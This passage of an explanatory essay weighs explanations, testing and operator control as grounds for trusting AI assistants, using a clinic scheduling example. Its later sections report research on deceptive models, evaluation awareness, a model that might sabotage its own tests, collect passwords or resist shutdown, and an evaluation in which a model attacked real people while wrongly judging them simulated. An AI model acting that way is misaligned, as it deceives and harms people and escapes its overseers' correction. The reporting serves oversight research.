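LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, instead produces attributions by making many altered versions of the case and recording the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, with versions closer to the original case counting for more. The weights of this simple model are the explanation. The simple model is a stand-in of the kind Rudin criticises, but it only has to match the original model near one case.

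The designer chooses how heavily LIME weights nearby cases, and this choice can change the answer. The clinic's two facts give only four versions of the case. If all four count equally, LIME gives the surgery 0.30 and the phone call 0.20, the same as the Shapley values. If the version with neither fact counts for almost nothing, LIME's values approach 0.40 and 0.30. Both pairs are valid, since the first averages over all four versions and the second describes what happens when one fact at a time is missing from this patient's case.

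### Explaining it in a sentence

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the case that would have changed the result. For the wound check, it could be "Had the visit been routine, the assistant would have moved it." Software finds one by searching for the altered case x′ that gets a different result and is closest to the real case x by some measure of distance. The search only needs to run the model on altered cases, so it works on a model whose inner workings nobody can interpret.

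An assistant usually has more than one counterfactual to choose from. The wound check would have scored 0.30 without the phone call and 0.20 without the surgery, and the assistant would have moved it in either case. So "Had the patient not phoned, the assistant would have moved the visit" is also true, but it could mislead the receptionist into thinking that a phone call is enough to keep an appointment, when a patient who phones but has not had surgery still gets a new date.

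A language model can also write a rationale and link it to sources. It might write, "The wound check stays on Thursday because the patient had surgery last week and the hospital asked for a check within ten days. She phoned on Monday about redness. The nurse is free at 2.30," with links to the discharge letter, the call log and the nurse's calendar.

This rationale is closer to what a colleague would tell her. It includes the ten-day instruction, which is missing from both the attribution and the counterfactual, and she can check for it in the letter. But the letter can only confirm that the hospital gave the instruction. The assistant might have kept the visit on Thursday for another reason, such as a gap in the nurse's calendar, and written the rationale afterwards.

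### What people want from an explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) criticizes most researchers in the field for relying on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation.

AI developers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation can mislead them, because the people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what will help someone who doesn't. *Explainable AI* (2017), by Miller and colleagues, compares this to inmates running an asylum. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and drew four lessons for AI.

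Suppose the assistant's first answer to the receptionist is a full report, with the urgency score, the threshold, the credits for the surgery and the phone call, the scores of the other eleven visits, and the timetables of everyone at the clinic. Each of Miller's lessons would change this answer.

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls that alternative the foil. People tend to ask when an event surprises them, according to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018). The receptionist's question, "Why is this one still here?", could have several foils. If she is comparing the wound check with the eleven visits that moved, the answer is the surgery and the phone call. If she expected it to move to Wednesday, the answer might be that the nurse is fully booked that day. If she wonders why the doctor isn't doing it, the answer is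 that the doctor is away. The full report contains all three answers, but she has to find the one she wants.

Contrastive questions are also easier to answer. *Explainable AI* credits this point to the philosopher Peter Lipton, who argued that an explainer only has to know how the two cases differ, not every cause of what happened. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that another philosopher, David-Hillel Ruben, doubts that explanation is contrastive by nature, and thinks traditional theories could account for contrastive explanations even if it were. Designers don't have to settle this dispute, because either way a short answer about one case is easier to produce than a complete account of a model.

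Miller's second lesson is that people expect an explanation to give one or two causes, selected from a possibly endless number. The nurse's working hours and the doctor's absence both helped put the wound check where it is, but the receptionist probably needs to hear only about the surgery and the hospital's instruction. But Miller also notes that people's biases influence which causes they pick, and an assistant that picks causes could omit the one that matters. If the urgency model also gave extra weight to patients who had complained before, the receptionist would want to know, but an answer limited to two causes might leave that out.

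The third lesson is that causes explain better than probabilities. Telling someone that "visits like this one are urgent 60 percent of the time" is unsatisfying unless they also learn why. A better explanation is "A wound can become infected in the days after surgery, so someone should look at it this week." Probabilities are still useful for other things, such as deciding how carefully to check the assistant's lists.

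Finally, explaining is social. Miller describes it as transferring knowledge in a conversation or other interaction, where the explainer considers what the other person already believes. A nurse who knows about wound infections might only need the date of the surgery, while the patient might want to know that the appointment is still on and that a nurse will see her.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a method called model reconciliation that puts this into practice. The system compares its model of the task with its estimate of the user's model, then supplies the few facts that would make its plan look reasonable to the user. If the receptionist believes that only doctors can check wounds, the plan will look like a mistake to her. The assistant then only needs to tell her that the nurse can do it too.

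The four changes reduce the full report to two sentences: "The wound check stays on Thursday because the patient had surgery last week and the hospital wants it checked within ten days. The nurse can do it." The receptionist can still ask about Wednesday. This answers her question much better, but it also gives her less to check. The changes come from research on what people find natural and satisfying in explanations, which is not necessarily what helps them notice an error.

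### A model that teaches people about itself

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) take the idea of explanation as conversation further. They propose that a language model should work out what its user knows and use this to teach the user about the model. They call this agentic interpretability, but it is a form of explainability, since the user learns from what the model writes and not by examining its internals. They call methods that do examine the internals "inspective".

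Their proposal has three components:

- The model takes the initiative. It might offer a clarification that the user didn't ask for, or suggest something to explore.
- The exchange runs over several turns, so the user can ask follow-up questions and the model can correct misunderstandings.
- The model and the user each build a mental model of the other, meaning an internal picture that they can reason with. The language model's picture may consist of no more than using what the user said earlier, for instance that she knows nothing about gravitational waves.

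Without any information about the user, a model has to guess what she needs or write at length to cover every possibility. Kim and colleagues also value the user's understanding for its own sake. They worry that people, especially those without technical training, will fall behind as models become more capable.

At the clinic, the assistant might notice that the receptionist keeps asking why certain visits aren't moved. It could tell her, unprompted, that it looks for recent surgery in the records, then show her three new appointments and ask which ones it would leave in place. If she picks a patient who phoned but had no surgery, the assistant can correct a misunderstanding that a single explanation of the wound check would not have uncovered.

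Kim and colleagues similarly suggest measuring success by asking a person to predict how the model will treat new cases, then comparing the predictions with what the model does. Where that comparison isn't possible, researchers can look at results in the task itself. If a model teaches chess ideas no human has thought of, for example, they could check whether the player's rating improves. An earlier study taught grandmasters such ideas from the chess program AlphaZero. Kim and colleagues imagine a language model teaching such ideas through dialogue, with puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone.

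These examples are hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiment. Experiments would be difficult because the user's replies are part of the method. Two people will have different conversations with the same model, so researchers can't easily repeat a result or isolate its cause. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people for quick, cheap trials, but the final test has to involve real users.

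The proposal also depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues concede that it may not suit a model that deliberately and successfully deceives people, since a conversation could miss important behaviour. They think inspective methods may be better for high-stakes work such as auditing a model for hidden goals. In 2025 they judged that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted researchers to develop the method while that was still true. The case for the method is therefore weaker for any model that has since given people reason to doubt its honesty.

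Their partial answer is "open-model surgery", in which researchers would question a model while changing its internal activity, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see inside it. This would help a laboratory more than a receptionist, who has no access to the model's internals.

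Even a cooperative model may be a poor teacher, because models often cannot explain why they behave as they do. Kim and colleagues compare them to native speakers who talk fluently but cannot state the rules of their grammar. The user and the model may have to work out the reasons together by trying hypothetical cases. The receptionist could ask the assistant to plan the same afternoon again without the phone call on record. The new plan would be better evidence than the assistant's prediction of what it would do.

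Kim and colleagues warn that the model's picture of the user may also change the model's behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways, and cite the TalkTuner study as an example. An assistant that simplifies its explanations for someone it takes to be poorly educated could leave out details that person needs to challenge it.

### Legal rights to an explanation

EU law gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions made about them, but the AI Act deals with operators mainly through separate rules on human oversight.

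The leading case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the EU's highest court what information the firm must provide.

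The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on automated credit assessment on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person assessed can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Telling them how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. Simply handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.

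The ruling comes close to recommending counterfactual explanations. It also implies that an explanation must be faithful, since it has to describe the procedure the firm actually applied and not just offer a plausible rationale. Those who favour explanation can cite the ruling in reply to Rudin, because publishing a model does not by itself satisfy the law. However, a points table as short as the clinic's would make a proper explanation easy to write.

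Companies cannot avoid the duty to explain just by claiming a trade secret. If a firm thinks an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law is not allowed to rule out access automatically in all such cases.

Article 86 of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, also gives people a right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not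 already provide it elsewhere.

Annex III of the Act lists these systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and the courts as examples of the areas the annex covers. The clinic's scheduling assistant is probably not on the list, but a system that scores job applicants could be. If a recruiter rejects someone based on such a score, the employer has to be able to explain what part the score played, so the recruiter needs to understand that too.

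In practice, nobody can use this right yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gives 2 August 2026 as the date it took effect. But an amending law, reproduced in the institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's slides presenting the proposed amendment, included in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), explain that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 may be in force but has no practical effect.

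Some people may have to wait longer for a right to an explanation, because the amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the rules start to apply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that installs a hiring system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design would therefore appear to owe rejected applicants no explanation under Article 86, though the applicants could still rely on the GDPR if the decision was automated.

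## The case for trust earned by testing and outside checks

Some researchers want people to rely on AI assistants for the same reasons they rely on lifts. Few people who use a lift could explain how its brakes work, but they trust it because engineers test lifts, inspectors check them, and someone is accountable for accidents. People take most medicines on a similar basis. In these researchers' view, the clinic's receptionist mainly needs evidence that the scheduling assistant does its job well, along with people who watch for failures and are responsible for fixing them.

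### Putting accuracy first in medicine

The philosopher Alex London defends this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). London argues that doctors often can't explain why their own treatments work, though people who object to opaque AI in hospitals often assume they can. Doctors used aspirin and lithium for many years without knowing how either drug worked, as *The Deception of Certainty* recounts, and they based other treatments on causal theories that turned out to be wrong. London therefore considers rigorous evidence about results more reliable than the theories offered to explain them. *"Just" accuracy?* quotes London as writing that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". An associationist decision relies on an observed pattern, such as patients recovering after they take a drug, without a known cause.

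Suppose one tool for spotting infected wounds gives clear reasons and misses 5 infections in 100, while another gives no reasons and misses 2. London's argument implies that the second tool is better, unless the first tool's reasons help doctors catch at least three of its misses. Researchers could test that in another trial.

The trials have to measure what happens when doctors use the tool, because a model can be accurate on past records and still harm patients, as the pneumonia model would have.

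Critics accept that much of medicine is opaque but doubt that this excuses opaque software. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* calls the human brain a "black box" too, since people rationalise their decisions afterwards, but points out that a patient can question a doctor about a decision. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that accuracy is not enough when AI allocates scarce medical resources, because a fair procedure also requires explanations. The clinic's early appointments are scarce, and a patient who gets a late one may accept that the assistant is usually right but still want to know whether it judged her by the same criteria as everyone else.

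London's argument is therefore most convincing when people agree on what counts as success, such as a healed wound. A trial can't settle a disagreement about who should get what, because people first have to decide what the trial should measure.

### When trust is warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in terms of contracts, which are stated expectations of a system, such as "the assistant never delays an urgent visit by more than two days". A person trusts the system if she believes it will keep the contract and accepts the risk that it won't. The system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can keep it.

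Trust in a system is warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it. One way to check is to make the system worse and see whether people's trust falls. Suppose the supplier installs a version that delays urgent visits ten times as often. The receptionist will soon lose confidence in it if she relies on a monthly count of errors, but not if she relies on the assistant's polite tone and tidy lists. In the second case, her trust was unwarranted even before the change, although the old version may have deserved it.

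Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust arises when people can see how a system reasons and find that it matches their idea of good reasoning, as the nurse might when she reads the points table. Extrinsic trust comes from evidence about behaviour, such as test results, a record of past use or the judgement of an expert who has examined the system. Testing can therefore justify trust even when nobody can interpret the model.

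The contract also determines which tests matter. A high score on a general reasoning exam says little about whether an assistant delays urgent visits.

### Who makes a system trustworthy

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, divides the work among three groups. He argues more broadly that designers can combine high automation with high human control.

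- Engineers make a system reliable through technical practices. They run benchmark tests, check the data for errors and bias, and keep audit trails, which are detailed records of what the system did. The model for these is the aircraft flight recorder.
- Managers make it safe by building a culture in which staff report problems. They review failures and near misses, and publish reports on what went wrong.
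- Independent bodies make it trustworthy by reviewing its design, operation and maintenance. Shneiderman's examples include regulators, standards organisations, product-testing laboratories, accounting firms and insurers.

At the clinic, the supplier's engineers might log every appointment the assistant moves. Each month, the practice manager might review the urgent visits that the assistant nearly delayed. An outside body might then check whether the logs are complete and whether the reviews lead to changes.

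Shneiderman uses the word "trustworthy" because people sometimes trust systems that don't deserve it. Outside review protects people from such systems only if the inspectors examine the part that fails. Shneiderman blames the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly on an automatic system that depended on a single sensor. Its designers believed it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, one of the regulators on Shneiderman's list, had certified the aircraft.

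Official accounts of trustworthy AI list the qualities a system should have, but not who should supply them. An expert group appointed by the European Commission set out seven requirements in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). NIST's 2023 framework lists seven characteristics, most of which correspond to those requirements.

| EU expert group's requirement | Closest NIST characteristic |
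|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | No separate entry, though the section on safety covers the ability to intervene |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency, including explainability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
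| Societal and environmental wellbeing | No separate entry |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent |

Both lists include explanation as one part of trustworthiness, so a supplier with excellent test results and no explanations would not fully satisfy either. But NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation for the other characteristics, which is close to London's order of priorities. An assistant that keeps delaying urgent visits would not be trustworthy even with a clear explanation.

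### What a clean test record can show

Suppose the supplier tries the assistant on 300 rescheduling requests and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent (one result has no bearing on the next), the chance of a clean record is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

An assistant that fails 1 percent of the time would pass 300 independent trials in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, and a worse assistant would pass them all even less often. So if an assistant passes all 300, statisticians say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. For n trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n.

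At a failure rate of 1 percent, an assistant that takes fifty actions a day would fail about once every two days. The assistant's true failure rate might be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this still allows at fifty actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | One every 2 days |
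| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 20 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | One every 200 days |

A nurse who needs five minutes to check each result would take 2,500 hours to check 30,000 trials, which is more than a year of full-time work. Monitoring after deployment can supply some of the missing evidence, since an assistant that takes fifty actions a day reaches 3,000 in two months. But someone still has to check those actions, and by then any failures have affected real patients.

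A test that finds failures can be more useful than one that finds none. In the supplier's earlier trial, the assistant delayed an urgent visit in four of a thousand requests. This puts the failure rate below about 0.9 percent with 95 percent confidence, nearly the same limit as 300 requests with no failures would give. But the trial also gives a best estimate of 0.4 percent, and the nurses can study the four mistakes for a common cause.

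The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the assistant's everyday work. If testers write thirty versions of each of ten requests, they may learn little more than they would from ten trials, and ten trials without a failure only put the failure rate below 26 percent. The overall figure can also be misleading for a group of patients the testers barely covered. If only six of the 300 requests involved a patient with recent surgery, six without a failure only put the failure rate for such patients below 39 percent.

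### Outside evaluators at AI companies

A clinic can test an assistant on the clinic's own appointments, but it can't inspect how the developer trained the underlying language model. Brundage et al. (2026) argue that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. In autumn 2026, two leading developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

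In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions but considers some of the relevant information too sensitive to publish, because it could help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators can see that information and report their conclusions. Anthropic says they need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff have this access and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

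METR's first publications after the announcement show how much these terms matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October, but carried out the review under older terms. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block publication but didn't use it, and it didn't remove anything.

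On 5 November, METR published two studies based on much deeper access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerned the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the evidence could help other developers move faster.

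So the outsiders were free to disagree with the company in public, which is good evidence that the check is real. But readers cannot examine most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Deeper access may make this problem worse, because evaluators who see more confidential information will have to leave more out of their public reports.

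OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further conditions from Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

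| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with "employee-like" access | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot block a report. METR can disclose that redactions affected the evidence. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. |
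| Transluce at OpenAI | A team for six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |

Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also report which access requests OpenAI refused. But it says its access is not the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

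Several researchers told NPR that the programme falls well short of that promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. Von Arx thinks these conversations matter because employees can tell outsiders what they have missed. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this work yet, that the company expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

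Shortly before METR's new access began, Gyges (2026) raised a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably bar such people from auditing those companies. Anthropic can also withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. METR's public disagreement in November weakens the claim that it cannot act independently, but METR still can't have a dangerous model taken out of service. It can only publish its opinion, and only for as long as Anthropic gives it access.

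Even if these programmes worked perfectly, they would cover only some of what the clinic needs to know. Apollo, for instance, investigates whether models try to undermine the controls their developers place on them. That matters to anyone who uses the models, but it doesn't show whether urgent visits will be kept on time, so the clinic still needs a trial on appointments like its own.

### This answer, on this day

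The receptionist has one list in front of her, and a good average doesn't show whether that list contains a mistake.

Testers can narrow her search. If all four failures in the trial involved short visits after surgery, she should check those visits first. Designers can also have the assistant show a confidence score for each new date, which helps only if the scores are accurate and she acts on them. Otherwise she needs information about the particular case, and an explanation is one way to provide it.

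This objection hardly matters for some systems. Shneiderman points out that nobody has time to review whether an airbag should inflate, so its safety has to depend entirely on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring. The receptionist, however, has time to check twelve names. Test results can help the clinic decide whether to use the assistant, but they can't replace her check of today's list.

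### Conditions change after the test

Shneiderman describes Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu outbreaks from people's internet searches so that health officials could send resources to the right places. It did well at first, but its programmers had not anticipated changes in search algorithms, people's behaviour and the social context. Its predictions became unreliable, and Google withdrew it.

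The clinic's assistant could go wrong in the same way. A new doctor might start performing minor surgery, or the supplier might switch to a newer language model without changing the product's name. The old test results would then describe a different job or system. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and rising computing costs are already straining the researchers who evaluate the most advanced models.

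Advocates of testing reply that the clinic can keep testing. It could save its 300 requests, add new kinds of visit as they arise, and rerun the whole set whenever the supplier changes the model. It could also ask a nurse to check a random sample of the assistant's work each week. These repeated checks make the safety case more expensive, but lifts also need repeated inspections.

### Models that suspect a test

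Unlike a lift, a language model can often infer that someone is testing it. A similar problem arose when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

Nobody has to program a language model to recognise a test. This ability has grown along with models' general capabilities, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

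A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harmless if the model would have behaved the same way without it. This consistency should be the goal, cheema argues, and Anthropic has not shown how close its models are to it. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a substantive choice. It found them in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better.

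A model might cooperate in tests but behave differently in use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* gives the example of a model deployed to defend a computer network, which could then collect passwords or resist being shut down. It adds that developers have used some models to debug the software that tests them, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage its own evaluation.

This is a more serious problem for the calculation about clean trials than a small sample is. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, we can't predict how it will behave at the clinic from 300 clean trials, or even 30,000.

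Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model believes it is in a simulation.

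Testers can make evaluations more realistic, for example by replaying the clinic's real requests unedited. Developers can also monitor models in use, often by having a second AI system review an agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. This monitoring would help catch a model that behaves well only in tests. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that make it possible are weakening.

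## The case for putting the operator's control first

Even a carefully tested scheduling assistant may delay an urgent visit, and the receptionist must then be able to correct the mistake. Some designers' main goal is for operators to be able to tell an assistant what to do, see what it is doing, and change, stop or undo its work. They argue against the older assumption that a machine can do more of a job only if people give up control.

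### Ten levels of automation

The assumption comes from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share the work of steering undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their ten levels of automation run from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. This is how they would apply to moving one appointment at the clinic:

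| Level | What the computer does | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The receptionist finds a new date herself |
| 2 | Offers every option | It lists all the free slots |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists three slots |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It proposes one slot |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It moves the visit when she presses a button |
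| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto | It moves the visit after ten minutes unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | It moves the visit and sends her a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It moves the visit, and she can look up the change |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | It moves the visit and reports only some changes |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It moves the visit whatever she thinks |

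The receptionist's usual screen, with twelve new dates and a button to approve them, is at level 5. From level 6 the assistant no longer needs her approval, from level 7 she can't stop a move before it happens, and from level 9 the assistant may never tell her about it.

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Designers can choose a different level of automation for each stage. The clinic's assistant could read every patient's record and estimate every visit's urgency without help, but leave the decision about dates to the receptionist. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) explain in their textbook chapter *Automation* how designers should then test their choice. Designers first consider its effects on the operator's workload, skill, complacency and situation awareness (noticing what is going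 on, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next). They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be, and revise the levels if necessary.

Researchers still grade AI systems on scales like this. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels, named after the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work, and at the highest, the user is an observer who can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these five levels to help decide how strictly a company should govern each of its AI agents, and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank.

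### Automation and control as separate dimensions

Shneiderman objects that a ladder of automation levels forces designers to pick a point between human control and automation, when a good design can have plenty of both. He replaces the ladder with a chart that has automation on one axis and human control on the other. Sheridan was also uneasy about the ladder's influence, and wrote in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

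| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycles and pianos, where people want to build their own skill | Lifts and phone cameras, where a person directs and the machine handles the details |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps and land mines | Airbags and pacemakers, which have to act too fast for anyone to intervene |

A phone camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands. But the photographer sees the picture before taking it, and can tap the screen if the camera has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it. Shneiderman thinks complex and poorly understood tasks should have this combination of high automation and high human control.

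Excessive automation is dangerous, as in the Boeing 737 MAX, but so is excessive human control, which lets people make deadly mistakes. Jets prevent one such mistake by allowing the reverse thrusters to work only when a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. A design that puts the operator's control first can therefore still limit what operators do. The clinic, for example, could block any move that takes a wound check past the hospital's deadline, even if the receptionist has approved it.

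The ladder's trade-off is real for a single decision, because either the receptionist or the software picks the slot. Shneiderman's claim makes more sense for a whole task, since a photographer who leaves the exposure to the camera may be more likely to get the picture she wanted. The four-stage version of the ladder partly allows for this, because it lets designers automate the analysis and leave the decision to a person. Shneiderman says this version still implies that full automation is the goal. That criticism seems too harsh, because the method has designers look for harm to the operator and revise their plans.

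### One painkiller pump, four designs

Shneiderman explains the chart using the example of a pump that gives pain relief to hospital and hospice patients. A patient might wake in pain at 3 a.m. on the night after an operation.

- With low automation and low control, a drip bag delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals. She gets the same at three o'clock as she did at two.
- With high automation and low control, a machine varies the dose according to the time, her activity and readings from body sensors. The sensors can't measure how much pain she feels, so if she is lying still, the machine might give her less.
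- With low automation and high control, she squeezes a trigger and gets a dose. If she squeezes again four minutes later, nothing happens, because the pump typically locks for six to ten minutes after a dose. It also limits the total over a period of one to four hours.
- With high automation and high control, she squeezes the trigger and software chooses a dose to suit her and her illness. She can find out why the pump limits her medication. Staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of these pumps, deal with faults and collect data for the next model.

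The fourth design is probably the best of the four, but it may not give the patient as much control as the third. In the third design, her trigger determined when she received a dose and how large it was, within the pump's limits, whereas the software now determines the size. The hospital's staff have gained control because they can see what hundreds of pumps are doing, and the patient has gained an explanation. Shneiderman rates both designs as high in human control without separating the patient's control from the hospital's.

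### Seeing the result before it happens

Shneiderman recommends six features for interfaces that combine control with automation. At the clinic they might look like this:

- A consistent way to form, express and revise a request. The receptionist can change "clear Thursday" to "clear Thursday after two" without starting again.
- A continuous display of the relevant objects and actions. All twelve visits stay visible on a calendar, with their old and new dates.
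- Quick, small, reversible steps. She can drag one visit to another day, and drag it back.
- Feedback on each action. The visit changes colour when she has moved it.
- Progress indicators. She can see that the assistant has placed nine visits out of twelve.
- A completion report. At the end she gets a list of what changed and which patients have been told.

These features are meant to make a system comprehensible, predictable and controllable. Readable models and explanations are useful to the extent that they help with this, and an interface may achieve it without them. Shneiderman still treats trustworthiness as a goal in itself, and relies on testing, management and outside oversight as well as control to achieve it.

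On the podcast Experiencing Data, Shneiderman said it had taken a long time to find even one good user interface for the kind of explanation that LIME and Shapley values provide after a decision. The alternative is to prevent the confusion that makes people ask for an explanation. Online checkouts and tax software do this by taking people through steps, letting them see what has happened so far and go back to change it.

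A preview would have worked well for the wound check. The receptionist would have seen the appointment move two weeks on the calendar and dragged it back to Wednesday. She wouldn't have needed the assistant's explanation, "next free slot with the same doctor."

But a preview helps only if the operator can recognise a bad result. If the calendar lists a wound check as "follow-up, 10 minutes", a two-week delay looks fine. The problem is worse with a tool that assesses photographs of wounds, because a nurse who previews the result "not infected" still doesn't know whether it is true. She needs the evidence behind the result, or a good reason to rely on the tool. A preview also doesn't explain why a patient's appointment was moved.

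### Delegating to a software agent

Some researchers think operators shouldn't have to direct so much of the work. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records debates on this question at two conferences. Maes, who led a software agents research group at MIT, wanted programs that learn people's interests and act on their behalf while they do something else. Shneiderman preferred direct manipulation, in which people point at visible objects and immediately see the effect of each action.

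Shneiderman showed displays that put thousands of items on one screen. One plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long officials had taken to decide on their treatment. Some of the points formed unexpected lines, which looked like a software bug but represented people from one county who had been brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. A person could spot this pattern immediately, but it is hard to see how anyone could have programmed an agent to look for it.

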